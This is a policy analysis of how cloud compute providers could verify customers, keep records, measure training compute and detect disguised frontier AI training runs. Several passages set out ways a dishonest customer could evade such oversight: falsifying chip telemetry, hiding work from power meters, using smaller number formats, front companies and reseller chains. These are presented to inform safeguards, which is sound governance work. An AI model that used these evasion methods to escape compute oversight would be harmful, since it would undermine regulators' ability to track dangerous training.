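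A provider can count chip-hours or record power consumption without breaking those promises, as long as its terms cover the collection. But it might have to look at content to follow a rule that required it to judge what a model could do, as Commerce's 2024 proposal seemed to. If the customer holds the only keys, the provider would have to redesign its service to comply. Lu concludes that policymakers face a trade-off between information that is easiest to measure and information that best indicates risk.

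### Does metadata preserve privacy?

Most monitoring proposals try to avoid this conflict by using only metadata, meaning information about a workload rather than its contents. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* calls its GPU readings "content-agnostic" because its classifier uses power, temperature, utilisation and memory readings without access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters. The term accurately describes what the classifier collects, but someone can infer hyperparameters from the same kinds of reading.

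In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) identified features of AI models using only a GPU's power and temperature readings. They ran language and image models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, and took about seven readings per second for two minutes at a time. Larger models drew more power, and models that produced text one word at a time drew power in rising steps as the text grew. A classifier trained on readings from known models identified a model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and identified the number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts within a layer) correctly in every test.

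Chaudhuri and colleagues considered what a malicious customer, rather than a provider, could see. When two customers share a GPU, each can see the power reading of the whole chip without special privileges. A provider can see at least as much. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that public clouds restrict customers' access to hardware readings because of this risk from other customers.

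The experiments covered only inference, and the language models were small and public, with at most about three billion weights. The classifier had also been trained on recordings of the same models, which an attacker would not have for an unreleased model running on thousands of chips. LLMPrism is more worrying for large training runs. It recovered information that customers had deliberately withheld, on clusters of more than a thousand GPUs, without earlier recordings of each job.

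So metadata is much less intrusive than inspecting code and data, but it isn't strictly private. Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data. How much it reveals also depends on how detailed it is. The French supercomputer Jean Zay records readings every ten seconds, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*. At that rate, a two-minute recording would contain 12 readings instead of the about 840 that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, which would blur any quick pattern but not a difference in average power. A monthly total of chip-hours would reveal far less about the model and may be enough for compute accounting.

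### What happens when monitoring data leaks

Anyone who breaks into a provider's store of detailed readings can learn as much from them as the provider could. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. One provider gave them a dashboard for their own four machines, but it also displayed somebody else's machine. They found that the dashboard used a key that could retrieve every customer's logs and readings, so the provider was separating customers only in what the dashboard displayed.

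The exposed customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data included live GPU utilisation, traffic between GPUs, project names, the number of requests to inference services and the names of resellers' own customers. Much of this data would be useful for classifying workloads, and the names of resellers' customers would be useful for identity checks.

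Other failures exposed less. On one cluster, a badly configured network let the testers see 532 machine names and connection points, some of which identified other customers. On another, the testers had rented four machines but could see 80. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) had published a finding of this kind in April, in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, and the provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword it.

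These individual cases do not show how common such problems are, and SemiAnalysis benefits commercially from attention to its ratings. The providers fixed the problems after the firm reported them. However, the testers mostly used known weaknesses and simple configuration checks, so a determined attacker could probably have found the same problems.

Providers already keep such data to run their services, so this risk exists without an oversight rule. A rule could make it worse by requiring more providers to collect detailed readings and keep them for longer. It could also conflict with good security practice. Nanos and colleagues consider it a design fault if a provider's employees can get privileged access to customers' logs without permission, but a provider might need something close to that to check on a customer without warning.

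A provider could reduce the danger by analysing detailed readings as they arrive and keeping only the results and billing records for the long term. But an investigator who doubted a result a year later would have only the billing records to re-examine.

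## Can a provider establish who its customers are and keep useful records?

A provider can identify an honest customer with ordinary paperwork, and it already bills for every chip-hour. Identifying the owners of a company that hides them is harder, as is keeping records that an investigator can still use years later. The cost depends mostly on whether the provider has to check every customer or only its largest ones.

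### A scheme for very large customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require thorough checks only above a compute threshold. It suggested starting at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached at the time. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and could lower it if training methods became more efficient or raise it if defences against misuse improved. Two months later, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported Executive Order 14110's figure of 10^26 operations as a first threshold.

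The check would usually happen before any computing started. Customers of this size have to reserve thousands of chips and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order. If the total amount of computing is uncertain, the provider would add up the customer's chip-hours, convert them to operations and issue warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

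The larger the cluster, the less time these warnings leave to finish the check. A cluster of 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the 80% warning would come on day 72 and leave 18 days. A site the size of Meta's Prometheus could do the same work in four and a half days, so the warning would leave about 22 hours, which is too little time to trace owners through several countries. The provider should therefore do the check when it signs the contract and treat the warnings as a backup.

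Some customers would cross the threshold without training a model that large. Egan and Heim note that experiments and refinements can bring a developer's total compute to between two and four times that of the training run. This matters less for an identity check than for most other oversight measures, because a customer included unnecessarily only has to supply some documents.

For the company itself, the provider would collect:

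- its name, legal status, registered office and tax number, with proof of incorporation
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- a broad description of what it wants the computing for, with details of any subletting.

For a customer's key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider would collect full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would then check this information against government registers at home and abroad. Egan and Heim think most customers could easily supply all of it, because their banks already ask for it.

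The customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to verify. Egan and Heim suggest comparing it with the type of cluster, the networking and the number of chip-hours ordered. If a customer says it will run many small experiments but orders one very large, tightly linked cluster, the provider has good reason to ask more questions. The provider can make this comparison without reading the customer's code or data.

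Among customers that crossed the threshold, the provider would report to the government only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. These might include companies on US sanctions lists or the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Other warning signs would be an unclear source of funds, or strong ties to a country of concern through the owners, board or managers. Egan and Heim also include requests for far more computing than current leading models need. This would flag the best-known AI laboratories whenever they made a large jump in scale, which could give the government early warning but would not suggest wrongdoing.

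### How far the comparison with banks holds

US banks must identify their customers and their customers' beneficial owners, assess each customer's risk and look more closely at the riskier ones. They must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim borrow most of this but use size to decide who gets the full check, whereas a bank may have to examine even a small customer closely if it seems risky. Egan and Heim also suggest a combined system, with light checks on all cloud customers and thorough checks on those above the size threshold.

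A compute provider can establish who a customer is about as well as a bank can. But it has less information than a bank for judging whether the customer's later behaviour is suspicious, because a bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of each payment.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that banks have international standards and cooperation that the cloud industry lacks, and that foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identities, so a customer that disliked American checks could go elsewhere. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers ordinary servers, but less so for one limited to the largest clusters, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Egan and Heim still consider international cooperation essential in the long run, and propose a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

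Banking history also shows that reporting rules need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators failed to enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, yet criminals still use shell companies to hide illicit activity. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

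### What a useful record would contain

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never became a final rule, would have made providers record the evidence a customer gave, how they checked it and how they resolved any discrepancies. These records would show that the provider did the check. An investigator trying to reconstruct events would also need to link the customer to particular machines and dates.

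| Record | Do providers already have it? | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, email and payment details | Mostly, though the details vary | Whom to question first |
| IP address and time of each access | Often | Where users appeared to connect from |
| Type and number of chips, their location, and the start and end of each rental | Yes, for billing | The largest run the customer could have carried out |
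| Amount of data entering and leaving | Usually | When something as large as a model's weights might have left |
| Owners and directors, with the evidence for their identities | New for many providers | Who controlled the customer |
| Stated purpose and later changes to it | New as a standard record | Whether the customer's account fits its usage |
| Running total of operations | New, but based on billing data | When the customer crossed a threshold |
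| A reseller's own customers | Usually held by the reseller | Who actually used the machines |
| Refused applications | New as a standard record | Whether a customer tried several providers |

Providers' existing records are less uniform than they may appear in the table. Companies told the Department of Commerce in an earlier consultation that providers normally require an email address and a payment method, but otherwise collect different information before opening an account. Commerce decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Egan and Heim would require these numbers, but from far fewer customers.

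The format can be simple. Providers would need to use the same names for the same chips, record times in a single time zone and give each customer one identifier across all its accounts. They could store the start and end of each rental instead of an entry for every hour. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 4,750 eight-chip nodes, so a stable 90-day rental would take about 4,750 entries, plus a few more whenever the provider replaced a faulty machine. A provider could also send a regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's records. The regulator could use it to detect later changes, but not to tell whether the original records were true.

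There is more disagreement about how long providers should keep the records. The Commerce proposal would have required them to keep records for two years, and SB 1047 for seven. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked for a maximum of 90 days. It argued that keeping information for longer than necessary attracts thieves and causes friction with allies that have strict privacy laws.

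Ninety days seems too short for records of ownership and rentals. A front company could train a model, close its account and wait three months before releasing the model, by which time the provider would have deleted the evidence. The privacy concern is reasonable but applies mostly to home addresses, identity numbers and detailed access logs. A provider could delete some of these sooner and keep the owners' names and the rental history for several years. Under the Commerce proposal, providers would describe any identity document they relied on but would not need to keep a copy.

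Commerce would also have restricted the records to employees who needed them for their work. Outside access could follow Heim and colleagues' approach, in which an authority needs legal grounds to request records. Logging every search would also be sensible, because Nanos and colleagues found a dashboard key that exposed all of one provider's customers.

Suppose a dangerous model appeared online and nobody admitted to training it. Specialists might estimate from its size and performance that the training took about 10^26 operations, or roughly 82 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation. Investigators could ask providers which customers had used that much in the previous two years, then compare the dates with large transfers of data out of each cluster and look up the owners. This would probably produce a short list of suspects, but it would not prove which of them had trained the model, because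 none of these records describes the model itself.

### What the checks would cost

The upper end of the Department of Commerce's estimate, $171.7 million a year, is more than 600 times the lower end of $270,672, mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The lower figure assumes 25 cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecoms resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It also assumes each company would check 1,000 new accounts a year instead of 100.

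Commerce assumed that each check would take a manager 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. In the upper estimate, these checks cost $71.5 million a year and updates to the companies' identification programmes cost $72.8 million, together 84% of the total. Dividing each estimate's total by the number of companies gives an average cost of about $11,000 to $93,000 per company a year.

The estimate is probably too low for a rule this broad, because it covers only the cost of managers' and lawyers' time. It leaves out software, secure storage, outside verification services and business lost when customers go elsewhere to avoid the checks. Twenty minutes may be enough to check one person's passport, but it is hardly enough to trace a company's owners through several countries. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Commerce put the government's own cost at $409,200, but the formula printed beside that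 figure comes to just over $1 million.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called 25 providers an "implausibly small number". It pointed to a census category that fits the rule's definition better and contains more than 17,000 organisations. If each of those spent $93,000 a year, the total would be about $1.6 billion, although many of them may have few foreign customers.

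BSA noted that costs could also grow because a provider would have to investigate every customer to find out which ones were foreign, even though the rule required it to verify only those. It would have to evaluate documents in different languages and look for ownership information even when the customer posed little risk.

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*), although in 2023 it had called for know-your-customer checks on advanced AI computing. These positions are compatible, because a company can support checks on a few very large AI customers and still oppose collecting data on everyone who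 rents a server.

A scheme limited to very large customers would cost much less. If each check took 500 hours of a lawyer's time at the $157 an hour that Commerce assumed, it would cost $78,500, less than 0.1% of a $100 million computing contract. Checking 50 such customers would cost about $4 million.

The number of customers covered would grow if the threshold stayed the same, though. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, with few in between. But 10,000 H100s can already perform 10^26 operations within a year, and OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could perform that many in two days. Even so, the scheme would cover a tiny share of all cloud customers.

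### Would the checks miss determined offenders?

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that malicious customers could easily get around identity checks with stolen identities or compromised accounts. It cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that such rules could enlarge the market for identity fraud. It also expected that compliance costs would lead some providers to withdraw free security services that small businesses and charities use.

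The U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that attackers often use prepaid cards and temporary machines that they can abandon quickly. In 2023, intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first system they broke into to others on the same network. An identity check that took several days could easily finish after the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also highlights the drawbacks of identity checks, and describes the proposal's alternative, exempting providers that run an approved programme to deter abuse, as more promising.

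These are strong objections to the proposal as a way to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, its original purpose, but much weaker objections to using it for checks on large AI developers. A stolen credit card won't pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the customer can't abandon the machines after an hour without losing the run.

Even some critics of the Commerce proposal accepted this distinction. BSA said KYC requirements could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models, and suggested 10^26 operations as a possible trigger for reports. But it wanted customers to make those reports themselves, which would remove much of the independent check that a provider could offer.

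CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several other trade associations signed, suggested limiting the AI reports to countries of concern. This would reduce paperwork and avoid offending allies, but a developer could evade reporting by setting up a company in an allied country.

### False identities, front companies and resellers

Forged documents are a poor way to obtain a very large cluster, because the customer also has to negotiate with the provider and pay tens of millions of dollars. Breaking into a legitimate large customer's account would avoid the identity check, but that customer would probably notice thousands of its chips running someone else's work. CCIA gives no success rate for either method, and its examples concern cyberattacks, which need far less computing power.

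Front companies are a greater threat because all their documents can be genuine. The company and its directors are real, but somebody else provides the money and makes the decisions. Checks on owners with at least 25% of a company miss smaller shareholders, and the separate test of "substantial control" depends on information that the company may conceal. A front company costs little to set up, but it is much more expensive to find people willing to put their names to it and to supply tens of millions of dollars with a believable explanation.

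The source of a customer's money may therefore be the most useful thing to investigate. A new company with no products or known investors would struggle to explain how it could afford 38,000 H100s, while a subsidiary of an established business would find this much easier. Egan and Heim expect some customers to keep hiding their identities and suggest that the government do its own investigations and spot checks. This is realistic if only a few dozen companies need attention.

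When a reseller is involved, the provider may have no direct relationship with the people who use its machines. The Department of Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers American providers had, because providers treat this as confidential, but it guessed that about half of the providers had at least one. BSA objected to holding providers responsible for resellers' customer checks, arguing that a provider cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making an honest effort. i2Coalition added that resellers guard their customer lists closely and that having to share them with suppliers would hurt their business. Resellers could avoid that harm by sending the lists to a regulator instead.

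A scheme for very large customers makes resellers easier to handle, because a reseller with enough chips to cross the threshold is itself a large customer. The provider could ask the reseller who uses its machines and require an identity check on any single user above the threshold. Network traffic could help test the reseller's answer. If a reseller claimed a hundred small customers but all its machines exchanged data as one cluster, the provider would have good reason to investigate, although the traffic would not reveal the user's name. A chain of several resellers would be harder to trace, particularly if some were in countries that required no checks.

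The Commerce proposal did not count the foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as an American provider. The subsidiary could therefore have rented out chips abroad without making the proposed checks, unless it qualified as a reseller of its parent's services.

Even a provider that identifies every customer correctly might have no legal reason to refuse a Chinese AI company, because renting advanced chips abroad under its own name may break no export rule. Heim and Egan recommended barring companies on the Entity List from computing above the threshold, which would give providers a clear rule for those companies but not for unlisted ones. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computing they had sold to each region. These totals could show that demand from China was rising, but sales to a Chinese developer's front company in Singapore would appear as sales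 to Singapore.

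## How well can a provider measure the compute a customer has used?

A provider can estimate a customer's total operations from rental records with one multiplication. The estimate is accurate enough to identify the few customers that could have reached 10^26 operations, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of two for any one of them. Readings from the chips are more accurate, as long as the customer doesn't interfere with them.

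Heim and colleagues distinguish two forms of compute accounting. Theoretical accounting estimates how much computation the rented machines could have done, while empirical accounting uses measurements of how much they did.

### Estimating compute from the bill

The theoretical estimate uses this formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The bill shows the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The provider has to assume the utilisation.

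Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, derive the H100's peak speed from its design. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. That comes to about 989 trillion operations per second. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so at 34% utilisation one chip performs:

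989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 38,200 chips. Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 would be right if the H100's peak were about 630 trillion operations per second, or if utilisation were 22%, but they don't state the peak speed they used. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would overlook one with 45,000, which could perform almost 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

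With newer chips, a far smaller cluster is enough. NVIDIA gives three peak training speeds for its Rubin chip, depending on how many bits the chip uses to store each number.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (10^15 operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.989 | 38,200 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.978 | 19,100 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 | 9,500 |
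| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 | 2,200 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 | 1,100 |

The figure in the last row is equivalent to about 15 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. It is probably too low for a real training run, because chips fall short of their peak speed in the smallest formats and developers tend to mix formats within a run. When Pedersen and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a GB200, an earlier NVIDIA chip, the 4-bit format was 6.1 times as fast as a wider format called TF32, although the peak speeds imply it should be eight times as fast. Even so, a rule that counted chips instead of operations would soon be out of date.

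### Where the theoretical estimate goes wrong

The number format could be the largest source of error. It doesn't appear on the bill, and on a Rubin chip the estimate for 4-bit training is almost nine times the estimate for 16-bit training. NVIDIA has already trained a large model on 6,144 chips using a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever number format it uses. It argues that two models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability when one uses 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit. A developer that moves to a smaller format therefore gets more useful training from the same chips, and the provider's estimate should reflect that.

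Peak speeds can also mislead because of sparsity. Some chips run faster when half of a model's weights are zero, because they can skip those calculations, and manufacturers sometimes advertise the faster speed. NVIDIA lists 50 × 10^15 operations per second for 4-bit inference on Rubin with sparsity, but 35 × 10^15 for ordinary 4-bit training. A provider that used the higher figure for a training run would overestimate the compute used by 43%.

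Utilisation varies less than number format but affects every estimate. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for training language models. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% over two weeks in a group of NVIDIA's own clusters. If a provider assumed 34%, its estimate would be 70% too high for a customer that achieved 20%, and 43% too low for one that achieved 60%. Assuming 100% would give a safe but unrealistic upper limit. In one of NVIDIA's tests, limits on power and temperature kept an H100 that was only multiplying large matrices to an average of 74% of its maximum clock speed.

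The bill also includes time when chips were idle, broken or repeating lost work after a failure. This seems to matter less in a well-run training job. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. The error would be much larger if a customer reserved a cluster and left half of it unused.

### Measuring what the chips did

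Pedersen and colleagues replace the assumed utilisation with one calculated from two readings on each chip:

utilisation = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are busy × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, and matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the operations in training. A provider can collect both readings without changing the customer's code or noticeably slowing it.

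The engineers compared this measure with the utilisation reported by developers' own software for 608 training jobs, each run on 8 to 5,888 H100s. Both methods gave an average utilisation of about 25%. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, a quarter of the typical value. They agreed more closely for large jobs, with an average difference of 2% to 12% of the reported utilisation for jobs on 768 or more chips, depending on job size.

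Some of the largest gaps between reported and measured utilisation came from mistakes in the developers' software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the chip readings gave 26%. The software had assumed parts of the model were larger than they were, so it counted about three times too many operations. A provider could therefore use its measurements to catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate misreporting.

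However, the readings show how busy a chip was but not which number format it used. To convert utilisation into operations, the provider has to multiply it by the chip's peak speed for that format. For the run on 6,144 chips, the engineers had to know how many operations used each format to calculate an overall peak. NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools can count operations in a particular format, but they slow the program down, and the engineers consider them unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

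The chips also perform operations that the developer may not count. Software often pads matrices to fit the hardware, which typically adds 2–3% to the operations for large matrices of convenient sizes. When software discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, the difference is larger, adding about a third to the work of each training step. In one job on 256 chips, the developer's count gave a utilisation of 26% and the chip readings gave 34%. Including the repeated calculations raised the developer's figure to 33%. A rule should specify whether such operations count, because including them could put a model over a threshold.

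A provider without access to these readings has weaker alternatives. It could measure how much data moves in and out of a chip's memory, but the number of operations per byte depends on the program. Network traffic shows which nodes worked together, as Huawei Cloud's system demonstrated, so it can help divide a customer's total compute among the customer's jobs, but it doesn't provide that total.

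Power consumption is a poor measure of compute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100 varied about 25-fold. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy by nearly a factor of two.

They then tested how much extra work someone could hide from a perfect power meter, assuming an inspector had confirmed the number format of the declared work. In one test, the declared work used about 22% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work was equivalent to another 41%, yet the total energy matched that of an honest run. They calculated that the hidden work could not exceed 116% of capacity, which is possible because it can use a faster format than the declared work. This limit falls to 66% if the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. That case is more realistic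 because they don't consider the 8-bit integers in their test viable for training a frontier model from scratch. Power readings can show that a rented cluster was idle, but they add little to a count based on the bill.

### From a customer's total to a single model

Even a correct total for a customer is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model on that provider's machines. The customer could also have trained the model partly elsewhere before bringing it in. Working out how much of the total went into training requires workload classification.

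The provider could ask the customer how it divided the total between workloads, but the answer might be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80% of its compute for inference when it is using the whole site for one training run. A cloud provider might notice this from the connections between nodes. It would find it harder to detect a developer describing one long run as a series of unrelated runs.

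The developer can calculate a model's training compute in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text on which it trains. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the developer counts only the parameters used.

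Erben and colleagues tested this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. At 34% utilisation, that cluster would take about 80 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer reported this model and the provider's records showed a rental of about 80 days, the records would match the report. If they showed 160 days, the developer would need to explain the other 80. Experiments, idle time or a second model could honestly account for them, but the developer might also have understated the number of training tokens.

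This comparison will catch large discrepancies more reliably than small ones. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates from hardware and from parameters usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two. A provider could therefore question a developer that reported a fifth of the compute its rental implied, but probably not one that reported 80% of it.

### What the Joint Research Centre's experts recommend

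The study by Erben and colleagues is the most detailed official advice on measuring training compute, although it does not represent the European Commission's position. They mainly recommend hardware-based estimates, which are simple, work for any training method and reveal less about the model. They would also require developers to report a parameter-based estimate, so that regulators could compare the two. They would accept averages for a whole cluster instead of logs from every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

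Their definition of training compute is narrower than what a provider can measure. It includes operations that update the final model's weights and calculations made specifically for that model during training. It excludes failed experiments and, with some reservations, generating artificial training data. The reservations are justified, because the AI Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count. A provider cannot tell from its bills which experiments a developer later abandoned.

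The experts suggest that developers report a model when they commit chips to its training, again after training, and again when the model is final. They place the first report three to four weeks before training in one passage, but between a few days and two weeks before it in another. The report would include the number and type of chips, the number format, the expected utilisation and the planned duration. A provider's records could directly confirm the number and type of chips and the duration.

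Some of the study's advice on verification seems too lenient. The study gives a difference of more than tenfold between the two estimates as an example of an implausible discrepancy. By that standard, a developer could report just under 10^25 operations for a run of 9 × 10^25 without raising suspicion. The study also recommends combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the smaller number. If the hardware estimate were 1.5 × 10^26 and the parameter estimate 0.7 × 10^26, the harmonic mean would be about 0.95 × 10^26. This is below the 10^26 threshold that the experts favour, although an ordinary average would be above it. It would be safer to use the higher estimate until the developer explained the difference.

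The experts also propose checking developers' reports against cloud providers' records. They consider this technically feasible, but they doubt that the AI Act lets regulators demand the data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for records as proof of compliance. Other proposed checks include protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

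The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a stricter standard for accuracy. Developers may estimate compute from hardware or from the model's architecture, but the estimates must be accurate to within 30% and developers must document their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A provider that assumed 34% utilisation for every customer would often miss that target. With chip readings, a provider could probably meet it for a large job if it knew the number format.

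### Cost and distortion

Theoretical accounting should cost a provider very little. The provider already has the bills, so it would need only a list of peak speeds and a program to keep a running total for each customer. Customers would have nothing to install, and their work would not slow down.

Empirical accounting requires more data. Two readings every 30 seconds from each of 38,200 chips would produce about 220 million readings a day, though the provider could reduce these to a daily average for each node. Getting counts from developers' own software may take more work. At NVIDIA, only about 20% of workloads reported their utilisation in this way, and adding the rest would have required changing their code.

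A customer can distort some of these measures much more cheaply than others.

| Measure | Likely error for an honest customer | How a dishonest customer could distort it | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill with assumed utilisation | Up to about 1.8-fold from utilisation, and almost ninefold on Rubin if the format is unknown | Use a smaller number format than it declares | None if the model still trains well |
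| Chip readings | About 2–12% for large jobs if the format is known | Interfere with the software that collects the readings | Almost none if it controls the machine |
| Memory traffic | Large unless the provider knows the program | Change how often the program fetches data | Probably slower training |
| Network traffic | Does not give a count | Change which nodes communicate, and when | Probably slower training |
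| Power | Up to about 25-fold if the format is unknown | Choose formats and data that need less energy | Limits the kind of work it can hide |
| Developer's own count | Usually within a factor of two | Understate parameters or tokens | None unless someone checks |

Chip readings are the most accurate of these measures but among the easiest to falsify. Ansari says manufacturers designed the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also finds that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. A customer could also avoid the tensor-core counter without changing any software, by using the H100's ordinary cores. But those cores perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle, so hiding a large run this way would be extremely expensive.

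A customer can hardly change the number of chips or hours on its bill, but to estimate compute from the bill, the provider has to assume a number format and utilisation, and it may be wrong about both. It can guard against underestimating by assuming that customers are efficient. If it assumed 8-bit training at 60% utilisation, it would calculate that a customer needs only about 10,800 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, instead of 38,200. More customers would then have to answer questions about their work, but it would be much harder for one to cross the threshold unnoticed on that provider's machines.

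## Can a provider recognise a large training run, even a disguised one?

A provider that knows how much compute a customer used must still determine whether it was used for training. Routine readings from the chips make this fairly easy if the customer hides nothing. In the best recent tests, a detector correctly distinguished training from other work about 98% of the time, and after being trained on disguised workloads it recognised most new disguises too. But those tests never involved more than eight chips at once, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings. Even a small false-alarm rate can also mean that many of the alarms are false, because nearly all the workloads a provider checks come from honest customers.

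### What sets training apart

During inference, a model makes a forward pass, in which data moves through its layers to produce a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This roughly triples the computation for the same data. The chips must also hold intermediate results in memory until the backward pass uses them, and then overwrite the weights, which inference leaves unchanged.

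Training also keeps the chips about equally busy for weeks, because each step processes a similar amount of text, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests. Each training step ends with the burst of traffic that Jiang and colleagues used to reconstruct training jobs at Huawei Cloud. Heim and colleagues add that a training run exchanges little data with the internet, unlike a service that answers users' questions.

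Scientific computing is harder to distinguish from training by its pattern of activity, because a climate simulation can also keep thousands of chips steadily busy. Ansari warns that power consumption alone cannot distinguish the two. The type of arithmetic is a better guide, because simulations often need higher-precision numbers than AI models do, and matrix multiplication is usually a smaller share of their work. A provider would need fairly detailed readings to see either difference, and these are difficult to collect from a bare-metal server.

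| Trace | Large training run | Inference | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working on one task | Tens of thousands | Smaller groups, though there may be many of them | Varies |
| Activity of the chips' cores | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand | Often steady |
| Traffic between nodes | Large bursts at the end of each step | Smaller messages | Depends on the simulation |
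| Traffic with the internet | Little | Frequent requests and answers | Usually little |
| Number format | Usually 16-bit or smaller | Usually 16-bit or smaller | Often 32-bit or 64-bit |
| Changes to weights in memory | Every step | None | Not applicable |

The last trace would be the most reliable, because a model cannot learn without changing its weights. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot currently observe it.

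Some forms of inference look much like training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tried to separate the two by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 fell within the training range. When a language model reads a long prompt, it processes many tokens at once, as it does in training, and the intensity is nearly identical. When it writes an answer one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching data, so the work is easy to tell from training. A provider therefore has to look at how readings change over time.

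### Screening customers before classifying their work

Heim and colleagues propose a process in which the automated detector is one of several checks. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model. This list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of chip and node. The provider then runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and uses the recorded readings to set thresholds or train a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings.

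After that preparation, the provider would apply four steps to any customer that uses or requests a listed configuration:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Ask the customer to declare what it will use the machines for.
3. Run the classifier on the workload and compare the result with the declaration.
4. Investigate further if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

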